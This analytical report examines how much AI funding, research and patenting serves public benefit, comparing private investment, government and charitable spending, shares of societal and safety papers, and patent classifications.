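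Investment then slowed. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) shows that total venture capital investment fell from $332.9 billion in the first quarter to $227.4 billion in the second, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports a further fall. Crunchbase put third-quarter AI funding at $102 billion, or 64% of all venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

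The money was also less concentrated by then. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each and together took about a third of venture funding, whereas four companies had taken 64% in the first quarter. Energy companies of all kinds raised $10 billion or more. Some of them may mainly supply data centres, but a measure that classifies investment by field and counts energy as public benefit would still include them.

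### What large technology firms spend themselves

Our World in Data notes that Quid's private investment figures exclude listed companies and firms' internal spending on research, wages and infrastructure. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported $376.1 billion of capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers) in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's count of their filings. That was more than all the investors in Quid's data put into AI companies.

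The gap is likely to widen. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion.

Adding the 2025 capital spending to Quid's listed areas would cut the public-interest share from 11% to about 5% if all of the spending were for AI and none of it served the five fields. Both assumptions are wrong. The companies' filings don't separate AI from other data centres, and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses.

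Adding private investment to capital spending would also count some money twice. AI developers rent much of their computing power, so money they raise from investors can go to the cloud companies that build the data centres. OpenAI, for example, has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud provider Oracle. If OpenAI pays part of that bill with investors' money and Oracle spends it on buildings and chips, the total would include that money once as private investment and again as capital spending.

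Hospitals and schools also rent computing power from these companies, so some of the $376.1 billion paid for machines that now help to read scans or mark homework. The filings don't show how much, because they don't break the spending down by customer.

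## How much do governments and charities spend on AI, and for what?

The US government committed about $5.9 billion to AI in 2024, mostly as grants for health research and general science. That is about 2% of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI companies the following year. The OpenAI Foundation, now the largest American charity by assets, awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. Under the payer measure, all of this money counts as public benefit. It is less clear what the money pays for, and published figures for the same government can differ more than tenfold.

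### American grants and contracts

Stanford HAI counts $15.9 billion in AI-related federal grants from 2013 to 2024, $3.9 billion in contracts and $0.65 billion in "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside the usual purchasing rules. Grants typically support work the recipient proposed, such as a university research project, while contracts buy something the government wants.

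These figures are obligations, which Stanford HAI counts only from the point where AI first appears in an award. An old software contract that gained an AI component last year therefore adds only its obligations since then. Spending has risen fast, and almost a third of the grant money dates from 2024.

Multiplying each agency's share by the 2024 totals gives this breakdown:

| Agency | Grants ($ million) | Contracts and other agreements ($ million) | Share of all obligations |
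|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 2,102 | 29 | 36% |
| National Science Foundation | 1,900 | Not listed separately | 32% |
| Defense | 112 | 600 | 12% |
| Energy | 311 | Not listed separately | 5% |
| Commerce | 268 | Not listed separately | 5% |
| All others | 358 | 181 | 9% |
| **Total** | **5,050** | **810** | **100%** |

The Defense Department made 74% of the spending on contracts and other agreements but only 2% of the grants. Because grants were six times as large, its share of the whole comes to 12%:

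(74.09% × $0.81 billion + 2.22% × $5.05 billion) ÷ $5.86 billion = 12%

The public-benefit share ranges from 36%, if only the health department's money counts, to 88%, if everything except defence does. Most of the difference is National Science Foundation money, which is hard to sort by field because the foundation supports research across the sciences.

### Why another count puts defence at 99%

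The US government buys AI almost entirely for its armed forces, according to researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of that potential value, or 98.9% by the researchers' calculation.

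The difference exists mainly because the Brookings count leaves out grants. It includes health department contracts worth at most $138 million over two and a half years, but the department awarded about $2.1 billion in AI-related grants in 2024 alone. A count of contracts is useful for seeing what the government buys from companies such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, but it misses most of the university research the government funds.

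The 98.9% is also a share of contract ceilings, which the government may never spend in full. It had obligated only 8% of the potential value, and most of the rest is in contracts that price each order separately. These large, open-ended contracts make defence's share of ceilings larger than its share of payments would be.

Still, the 12% figure may already be too low, because it describes 2024 and contracts have grown since. The Brookings obligations come to roughly $2.8 billion a year. If defence received 98.9% of that, and grants stayed at their 2024 level, defence's share of all federal AI spending would be about 37%. This rough upper estimate mixes two methods of counting, and neither includes secret programmes, which could make the true share higher.

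### Checking the growth rate

Denford and colleagues report that federal AI obligations rose by 966% between their 2024 and 2026 studies, but their articles give different starting amounts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* gives $675 million. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published a month later, gives $355 million with the same percentage increase.

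Only $675 million fits a rise of 967% to $7.2 billion, since a rise from $355 million would be more than 1,900%. The smaller number looks like a copying error, because it is the potential value of contracts in the team's 2022 study. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza), an article by the same researchers for IBM, also uses $675 million.

Government buying of AI has clearly grown a great deal, but the 966% figure compares periods of different lengths, so even using the right base wouldn't give an annual growth rate. The three studies cover contracts from October 2016 to January 2022, January 2022 to September 2023, and September 2023 to March 2026. The 2024 totals also seem to pool the first two batches, because they include 657 defence contracts and the second batch had only 489 contracts in total.

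### What makes a grant an AI grant?

Grant totals depend on the definition of an AI project. An earlier OECD study, described in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, searched the abstracts of research funded by 13 public bodies in eight countries and the EU. It classed a project as AI-related if the abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones. "Neural network" was ambiguous because it can refer to a brain. Projects that used existing AI tools to research something else, such as a disease, also counted.

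By this method, funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of that rise came from gaps in the early data. Among funders with continuous records, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018.

In 2019 the EU was the largest single funder, followed closely by two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Together the agencies probably awarded well over $1 billion that year, but Stanford HAI's figures imply only about $0.43 billion in AI-related grants from the entire US government. Different search terms and rules for counting multi-year awards may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, the $5.05 billion figure for 2024 can't be assumed to be accurate to within a few per cent.

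The OECD project also found that six of the 13 funders most often supported particular AI fields or techniques, such as computer vision, while the others leaned towards applications. Whether those applications were medical depended on the funder's mission. The agency that awards a grant is therefore a fair guide to the grant's subject only when the agency has a narrow mission, rather than funding science in general.

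### European contracts and EU programmes

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI-related contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The United Kingdom accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. About a third of the total came in 2024.

Stanford HAI sorts these contracts by the buyer's activity. In 2024, general government bodies accounted for 63% of the spending, and health and education bodies for 14% each. This only roughly shows what the spending was for, since a national agency that buys a system for detecting disease outbreaks could count under general government. The published categories don't list defence separately, so there is no European equivalent of the 12% figure.

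The European and American totals aren't comparable. The European figures understate spending by leaving out grants, which made up 86% of American obligations in 2024. They also overstate spending on long-term purchasing agreements, because they record the amounts governments awarded, which for these agreements are usually ceilings.

The European Union's AI spending is even harder to follow. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, traces it through research grants, regional development funds, loan guarantees, pandemic recovery money and a defence fund. Each has its own reporting rules, and the EU has no common label for AI spending. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended creating one. The European Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden, and the member states backed the refusal.

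The lack of a label makes it easy to announce the same money twice, and so to count it twice. In 2018 the Commission set out to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from 2021 to 2027, mainly through the Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes. Warso and Keseru found that the Commission later presented the same figure, drawn from the same programmes, as a new milestone in its Apply AI Strategy.

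### Governments as investors

Governments also buy stakes in AI companies. China does this through guidance funds, which pool state and private money to invest in industries that officials favour. Stanford HAI's figure for private investment in China excludes these funds, so it understates the capital available to Chinese AI companies.

Good estimates of the missing amount are scarce. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) note that less information is available on China than on other countries. They cite an estimate of Chinese public spending on AI research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based on finance ministry data. Announced fund sizes are a poor substitute for such estimates because they can include private money and money not yet raised.

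Europe has similar funds on a smaller scale. The European Tech Champions Initiative, which backs investors in fast-growing companies, has €3.85 billion in commitments from six countries and the European Investment Bank Group, the EU's public lender. AI is only one of its priorities. The group has committed €1.25 billion to a successor, the only money promised so far. It hopes to raise €15 billion and projects up to €80 billion of investment once private partners join.

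Such investments are hard to classify by who pays. The money is public, but the fund may expect a return, and the company that receives it sells its product like any other company. Adding these government investments to the private total would also count some deals twice, because Quid's data already include some government stakes.

### Public computers

Some governments pay for computing power instead of research projects. In the EU, this money goes through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership that buys and operates supercomputers. It now supports 19 "AI Factories", which are supercomputing sites suited to AI work, and plans much larger "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced processors each.

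The EU has capped its contribution to all of EuroHPC's work at €4.12 billion. It can pay at most 17% of the cost of building a gigafactory, or €680 million for a €4 billion site. National governments and private partners are supposed to provide the rest. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion facility to help build up to five gigafactories, but Warso and Keseru report that as of June 2026 it had not settled the facility's legal and financial structure.

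Counting machines gives a rough idea of who is building. Stanford HAI lists the supercomputers for large-scale AI training that states own or back:

| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

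The table gives a small university machine the same weight as a very large national one. It also includes joint projects with companies. Private owners still hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing power.

Companies can use publicly owned computers for commercial purposes. According to Warso and Keseru, EU officials mostly presented supercomputers as tools for science in 2018, but by 2026 they were presenting them as a way to keep European industry competitive. A start-up that trains an advertising model on a subsidised machine adds to the public share under the payer measure, even though its purpose is commercial.

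### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

A charity's wealth, pledges and payments can differ greatly, as they do at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $167 billion | Estimated value of its assets at the end of 2025 |
| $25 billion | A commitment from October 2025, with no time frame |
| At least $1 billion | Planned spending over the year from March 2026 |
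| $1 billion | Grant commitments it approved in the eight months to December 2026 |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Payments in the same eight months |
| About $41 million | Grants it awarded in 2025 |

The asset and 2025 grant figures come from a tax filing the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The figures for the past eight months appear in IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing.

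The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The OpenAI Foundation says its $1 billion plan includes early spending towards the $25 billion commitment, which according to Newsday came without a schedule. Approved grants may also take years to pay out.

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is shares in OpenAI and rights to more of them. The foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. If it paid out 5%, it would spend about $8.4 billion a year, more than the US government obligated for AI in 2024. Its 2025 grants came to about 0.02% of its year-end assets.

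The OpenAI Foundation also had few staff to make grants on that scale. It announced its first hires in March 2026 and later advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. Payments have sped up since 2025, and a low first-year figure is a poor guide to what the foundation will eventually spend.

The planned $1 billion would fund life science and health research, along with efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's (Fortune, 2026). Some of this work develops or uses AI, and some deals with its consequences. A grant to retrain workers who lost their jobs to AI, for example, may be valuable without counting as AI research or deployment.

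The same problem affects the grants the foundation has already made. Its People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025, almost all of the foundation's giving that year. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the recipients could spend the money as they chose. A second round in October 2026 gave $50 million to 163 groups that provide community services, run arts organisations or report local news. These groups are free to use any AI tool or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). A grant from the fund could therefore pay for something unrelated to AI, such as a new roof for a theatre.

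A full count of charitable money would add other funders, such as the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and two newer ventures, Humanity AI and Current AI. It would need to separate each funder's pledges from its payments in the same way.

### How public money compares with private investment

Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI with $285.9 billion of private investment. The gap is larger than it looks, because the public figure covers twelve years and the private figure covers only 2025. Federal obligations in 2024 were $5.9 billion, or 2% of private investment in 2025. Worldwide private investment more than doubled in 2025, and if American investment did too, federal obligations in 2024 were around 4% of that year's private investment.

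Including charitable money would not raise this percentage much. The $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation recently approved would raise it from 2% to 2.4% of private investment. If all other charities together gave five times that amount, the total would still be only about 4%. The percentage would be smaller if private investment included what large technology firms spend from their own revenue. However, the federal figures leave out spending by state governments and the ordinary university budgets that pay many AI researchers' salaries, which would raise the percentage.

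Public money matters more in health. The US health department's $2.1 billion in 2024 equals about 8% of the $27.2 billion that investors worldwide put into medical, pharmaceutical and biotech AI companies in 2025. That is only one department of one government, so the total public share must be higher. The department pays largely for research, whereas investors also pay for sales teams and factories.

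### Why Europe's estimated public share is 27%

Fonteneau and colleagues estimate a much larger public share, 27%, or €69 billion of the €257 billion invested in AI by the EU's 27 countries in 2023. Most of the gap between 2% and 27% probably comes from differences in what the researchers count, though Europe may well also rely more on public money than the United States does.

Their definition of investment covers almost everything an economy needs to use AI. Skills, which include the pay of computer specialists and university teachers, make up 41% of the total, data and equipment 37%, and research and development only 13%. If a hospital employs a technician to run an AI system, part of her salary counts as AI investment. The American figures would include it only if a federal grant or contract paid for it.

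The estimate also defines "public" by industry. Public administration, defence, education, health and social work count as public, and everything else as private. The public total therefore includes a private clinic's computers but not a state-owned railway's. The OECD labels the results public and private, but in the terms used here the estimate is a field measure.

The AI shares behind the estimate are uncertain too. The researchers estimate how much of a country's computer equipment is for AI by dividing its AI patents by its patents in information and communication technology. They identify the two groups of patents by different rules, and in one country the ratio reaches 133%, which would mean it spends more on AI equipment than on all computer equipment. Countries with no AI patents get a ratio of zero, which implies that they bought no AI equipment.

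The total ranges from €220 billion to €294 billion depending on the assumptions, but that range doesn't account for the choice of definition. The European Commission's research centre had estimated AI investment in the EU at €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020. Investment certainly grew over the next three years, but it is very unlikely to have grown fourteenfold. New international accounting rules treat AI as an asset for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029 or 2030.

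## What do research papers show?

Research papers usually state their aims, while spending records seldom show a project's aim. Of about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, 12% had a main research question about ethics or society. Other researchers have found shares from 4% to more than half, because they sampled different papers and looked for different things. Nearly all of these counts use the purpose measure or the field measure, and none tracks who eventually gained or lost from the papers.

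### Societal questions in 102,000 papers

The 12% figure comes from *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025). It is based on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference has accepted it. The papers came from four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. Including computers and society raises the societal share, because that category is largely for work on ethics, law and social effects. Leaving out the machine learning category, which holds much of the work on general methods, probably raises it too.

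Two research assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences as societal or not. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier (a program that sorts text) and ran it on the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each paper, where they could extract them. They also had a language model write out each paper's main question from the title and abstract, and ran the classifier on that question.

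A sentence counts as societal if it concerns an ethical value, such as fairness, privacy or safety, or a public issue, such as health, misinformation or climate change. The 12% therefore includes both papers that apply AI to social problems and papers about problems that AI causes. The public issues also include surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the classifier can't distinguish papers that develop these technologies from papers that warn against them.

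Even a passing reference, such as a mention of political tweets as data, was enough for a sentence to be labelled societal. But the labelling rules were oddly strict in some cases. In one of the researchers' own examples, a sentence about a system that recognises names and other entities in low-resource languages is not societal because it stresses accuracy. It would have counted if it had been about equal access to language tools. The labels reflect how researchers describe their work, which is a reasonable way to apply the purpose measure but is weak evidence of who benefits.

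The classifier was right on 94% of test sentences. Its accuracy on ordinary papers is probably lower, because the researchers chose about half of the labelled sentences for containing words such as "fairness" or "misinformation". They also trained it on sentences from papers, not on research questions written by a language model.

The estimate also depends on how confident the classifier must be. When the researchers required 80% confidence instead of 50%, the average share of societal sentences in papers by computer scientists fell from 7.7% to 4.3%. They also report that 26% of all sentences were societal, which is hard to reconcile with their averages, since no type of team averaged more than 21%. The 12% figure for research questions doesn't have that problem.

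Comparisons between teams are more reliable. Only 8% of papers by teams of only computer scientists and engineers had a societal question, against 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars. Some of this difference seems to arise because social scientists join projects that were already about society. Measured by sentences, the gap was 13 percentage points, and it fell to 5.6 points after the researchers accounted for subfield, year, team size and paper length.

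The societal share rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend, but computer-science-only teams came to write more of the societal sentences, from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists fell from 26% to 4%. Markus and colleagues suggest that conferences may have prompted this shift by asking authors for statements about social impact, or that computer scientists may have turned from basic methods to applications.

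Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. If 12% of AI publications were societal papers in both years, the number of societal papers rose from roughly 12,000 to 31,000.

### What highly cited papers say about social need

The most influential machine learning papers rarely explain what need in society they would meet. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They graded how each paper justified its project:

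| Treatment of societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention | 68% |
| States a need without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Explains the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explains the connection rigorously | 4% |

The share of these papers that address a social need is 32%, 15% or 4%, depending on how strict the criterion is. Only one paper discussed possible negative effects, and one other mentioned them. 96% of the papers promoted their performance, and none mentioned justice or autonomy.

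These percentages describe 100 papers that the researchers chose for their influence, so they aren't an estimate for the whole field. All of the papers predate ChatGPT. A paper can also be useful without discussing its uses. For example, a faster training method might help a hospital read scans even if the paper discusses only speed. The study is better evidence of what machine learning researchers approve of, since, as Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write conference papers to win over reviewers.

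Later studies cover far more papers but don't repeat the four grades, so they can't show whether the 4% has risen. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, which were searched for ten values, including societal implications. Seven of the ten became more common in the AI subfields, which the researchers read as a sign that authors now state their values more clearly. Authors could do that without changing what they work on, and the study doesn't give the overall share of papers that mention society.

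Researchers also face a trade-off between how many papers they cover and how carefully they assess each one. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot. A program can find the word "healthcare" in 200,000 abstracts much more easily than it can judge whether a paper contains a serious argument that its method would help patients.

### Applied research outside computer science

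Samples of computer science papers miss most of the work that applies AI in other fields. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, which defines social good by the United Nations' goals, covers about 309,000 papers that use language technology or related methods. It separates papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language technology, from papers published elsewhere.

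Since 2020, 17.4% of papers in the ACL archive have addressed a social-good topic. Outside the ACL, the share is 55% in social science journals and conferences, 52% in health and medicine, 44% in life and earth sciences, and 18% in physics and mathematics. For 161 computer science venues outside the ACL, the researchers' figures imply a share of about 15%. Fewer than 5% of all social-good papers since 2020 appeared in the ACL archive.

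The low shares of social-good papers in computer science are partly due to where people publish. A team that uses AI to predict sepsis will often send its paper to a medical journal, where doctors will read it. Authors who regularly publish with the ACL were about three times as likely to address social good when they published outside it.

Among papers using language technology, social-good papers tended to appear in less-cited journals and conferences than other papers within most disciplines, including computer science. A sample of the most-cited machine learning papers, like the one Birhane and colleagues read, would therefore tend to leave out social-good papers.

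Counting papers by field can also exaggerate how much research is for public benefit. If every paper in a health or medical journal counted, the total in this dataset would be 26,734, but the researchers' classifier accepted only 14,021 of them. The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 77.5% of the 200 papers they checked, and correcting for such errors can noticeably change the estimated share. Because the UN goals include economic growth and industrial innovation, a purely commercial project could also qualify.

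### Safety research

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It is worth counting separately because people disagree about whether it is a public benefit, and because it has grown quickly. At three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only ICML and ICLR.

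A language model produced those shares by classifying all 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts. The growth rate is less informative than it looks because there were only about nine safety papers in 2019, but the roughly 1,000 in 2026 are a substantial body of work. Safety was defined fairly narrowly, so papers on fairness, and most papers on truthfulness or on explaining a model's decisions, went into other categories.

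A broader count includes many more safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, and puts that at 21% of the world total. This implies a world total of about 56,000, compared with the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted over a slightly longer period. The observatory's count doesn't show what share of all AI research is about safety.

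The rise at the conferences is consistent with the flat trend that Markus and colleagues found, because their data end in 2024 and cover many other topics, some of which may have shrunk as safety research grew.

The argument for counting safety research as public benefit is that a dangerous system would mostly harm people who never bought it. Interpretability was the largest safety topic at the conferences, with 657 papers. CSIS gives it as an example of research that firms underfund.

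Sceptics argue that much safety research is ordinary product development. The second-largest topic, with 457 papers, was alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is both safer and easier to sell. Companies would have paid for some of this research anyway, so it may add little to what would have happened without a concern for safety. Some critics also argue that better control methods let companies release powerful systems sooner, which could leave the public worse off.

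People also disagree about which harms matter, and counting papers can't settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will see safety research as protecting nearly everyone, while someone more worried about biased hiring software or police cameras may see it as a distraction from people who are being hurt now.

Whether AI safety papers count as public-benefit research depends on the measure. Most qualify under the purpose measure, since their authors say they want to prevent harm. The payer measure splits them. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 of the 2,328 papers, and 120 credited the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Markus and colleagues treat safety as a societal value, but none of the UN goals is about AI safety, so a count based on those goals would probably leave out many of these papers. It seems best to report safety separately and let readers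 decide whether to add it to the public-benefit total.

### Industry's share of research

Companies write a small minority of AI papers but build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to universities, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to companies and 4.6% to non-profits. In the United States, the company share was higher, at about a quarter. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, and universities produced one on their own. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

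*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) attributes industry's dominance of AI research to companies' advantages in data, computing power and staff. It reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went to companies, universities or governments, the share choosing companies has since fallen from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. (The 2024 figure is 63% if one includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.) Companies hired about as many in both years, 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who stayed in universities rose from 79 to 145.

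In the sample of influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. When they also counted papers with corporate funding, the later share was 79%.

Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022, but only six among those of 2024. Companies may be holding back their best work, and some of the decline could come from a move towards writing papers with universities. The count must exclude these joint papers, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024.

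*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) gives some reason to think that it matters to the public who writes AI papers. It found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stagnated, and that research involving companies was less diverse than university research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, which needs large amounts of data. They did relatively little work on health applications or the ethics of AI.

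This fits the worry that firms neglect projects whose benefits they can't collect, but doesn't prove it, since researchers may also converge on a method because it works. The study also predates the general-purpose models that now let people apply one method to many problems. Stanford HAI describes AI research in 2024 as still concentrated in a few core topics, though spreading into more areas. Generative AI featured in about 34,000 of the year's 258,000 publications.

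### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied how published research on computer vision (software that interprets images) is later used. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them, and searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance.

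Of the 1990s papers cited in patents, 50% were cited in at least one surveillance patent. For papers from the 2010s, the share was 79%. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. The same pattern held at most institutions, including leading universities, which suggests that it is not due to a few specialised laboratories.

The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. Of these documents, 90% described technology that could extract data about people, and 68% concerned human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only 1% dealt solely with something non-human. They published a later version of the study in *Nature* in 2025. For that version, Nature Asia (2025) reports that 90% of papers and 86% of patents described technology that could extract data about people.

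The 79% covers only papers that a patent cited, so it isn't the share of all computer vision research that ends up in surveillance. A patent that mentions surveillance also doesn't show that anyone built the product. Inventors often list many possible uses to make a patent broader. If they list surveillance more often now than they did in the 1990s, that would account for part of the rise.

Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance broadly. They include any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people, and they count images of homes, offices and roads as human data. Software that detects when an elderly patient falls could fit this definition. A study of AI for social good would classify some of the work they count as surveillance as health or transport research.

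Even with a stricter definition, the study would be evidence against counting all publicly funded research as public benefit, because classifying research by who paid for it takes account of a university team's grant but not of what others later do with the team's method. Patents are closer than stated aims to a measure of outcomes, but they are still far from showing who gained or lost.

### Shares by definition

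The shares below come from different samples, so averaging them would be meaningless. The first five rows show how much the share changes within a single study when the standard or the authors change. The last row records where authors work, which is only a rough guide to who paid them.

| What counts | Papers | Share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question concerns ethics or society | About 102,000 arXiv papers, 2014 to 2024 | 12% | Purpose |
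| The same, computer-science-only teams | Part of the same sample | 8% | Purpose |
| The same, teams with social scientists or humanities scholars | Part of the same sample | 35% | Purpose |
| Any mention of a societal need | 100 highly cited machine learning papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 | 32% | Purpose |
| Rigorous link to a societal need | The same 100 papers | 4% | Purpose |
| Topic fits a UN goal | ACL archive, since 2020 | 17% | Field |
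| Topic fits a UN goal | Language-technology papers in health and medical venues | 52% | Field |
| AI safety, narrowly defined | ICML and ICLR, 2026 | 8% | Field |
| Authors at universities, governments or non-profits | AI publications worldwide, 2024 | 85% | Closest to payer |

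## What do patents show?

Between 2014 and 2023, patent offices published about 54,000 inventions in generative AI, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. About 10% of them were for life sciences, 2% for education, and 0.2% each for energy management and agriculture. These shares, which use the field measure, are hard to interpret because more than half of the inventions are in a category for software and anything WIPO could not place, and because people who want to give an invention away often don't patent it.

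### How researchers find AI patents

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers train software to recognise AI patents. The first release of the US patent office's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset covered 13.2 million granted patents and published applications. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 15.4 million documents published from 1976 to 2023.

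The dataset covers eight component technologies:

- machine learning
- computer vision
- speech
- natural language processing
- knowledge processing (storing facts and deriving new ones)
- planning and control
- evolutionary computation (methods that improve through random variation and selection)
- AI hardware

For each of the eight AI technologies, the researchers trained a model on patents that clearly belonged to it and patents that clearly didn't. The model scores every document from 0 to 1. A common rule is to count a document as AI if it scores at least 0.5 for any of the eight, but users can set a stricter threshold to reduce false matches, though this misses more real ones.

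The dataset's accuracy is disputed. Pairolero and colleagues read 229 documents on which the old and new versions disagreed. Among these, 68% of the new version's AI labels were correct (its precision), and it found 79% of the AI documents (its recall). In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall for their own classifier, which is built on a language model, but only 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall for the US office's approach.

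That comparison probably makes the new classifier look better than it is. Fang and colleagues tested it on examples held back from the US office's training data, many of which the office had chosen because they were easy to label. The office's model probably has low figures because it was tested on harder examples. Better evidence for the new classifier is that patents only it labels as AI cite undisputed AI patents more often than patents only the office's model labels as AI.

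Fang and colleagues also applied their classifier to Chinese patents and checked it using citations and vocabulary. It labeled 651,630 of the 5.4 million patents China granted from 2010 to 2023 as AI patents. In 2023, AI patents made up about a fifth of new patents in both countries.

The number of AI patents counted can vary more than tenfold depending on the method used to identify them. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on US patents from 1990 to 2019. The narrowest found 54,000 AI patents and the broadest found 595,000. Only 1.4% of the patents found by at least one method were found by all four.

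### From technique to application

The eight component technologies are techniques, so they don't show what an invention is for. A computer vision patent might be for finding tumours or for following shoppers around a store. To find out which, researchers can check the patent's official subject codes, search its text for terms such as "irrigation", or read it.

WIPO took this second step for generative AI in a 2024 report. It gathered candidates with keywords, subject codes and an AI search tool, then used a classifier to remove false matches. In a sample test, the classifier had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. WIPO counted patent families, each of which combines all the filings that cover one invention, and sorted them into 21 application areas. Nine of them are shown here:

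| Application area | Patent families, 2014–2023 | Share of all families |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other | 29,892 | 55% |
| Life sciences | 5,346 | 10% |
| Document management and publishing | 4,976 | 9% |
| Business solutions | 4,801 | 9% |
| Education | 1,097 | 2% |
| Computing in government | 463 | 0.9% |
| Military | 134 | 0.2% |
| Energy management | 105 | 0.2% |
| Agriculture | 97 | 0.2% |

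WIPO's *Top Industries Leading in Generative AI Patents* (2026), a summary graphic, labels its largest category "Software", but that category also includes the many patent families that WIPO couldn't assign to an application. A general method for generating images could be counted there even if hospitals later use it.

A patent family can belong to several areas, so the 21 areas add up to 62,433 entries. Health, energy and education account for 10.5% of the entries, or 20% excluding software. The same fields received 11% of private AI investment in 2025, or 20% excluding infrastructure. The match is probably a coincidence, since the patents cover only generative AI and come from an earlier decade, and a minor invention counts the same as a major one.

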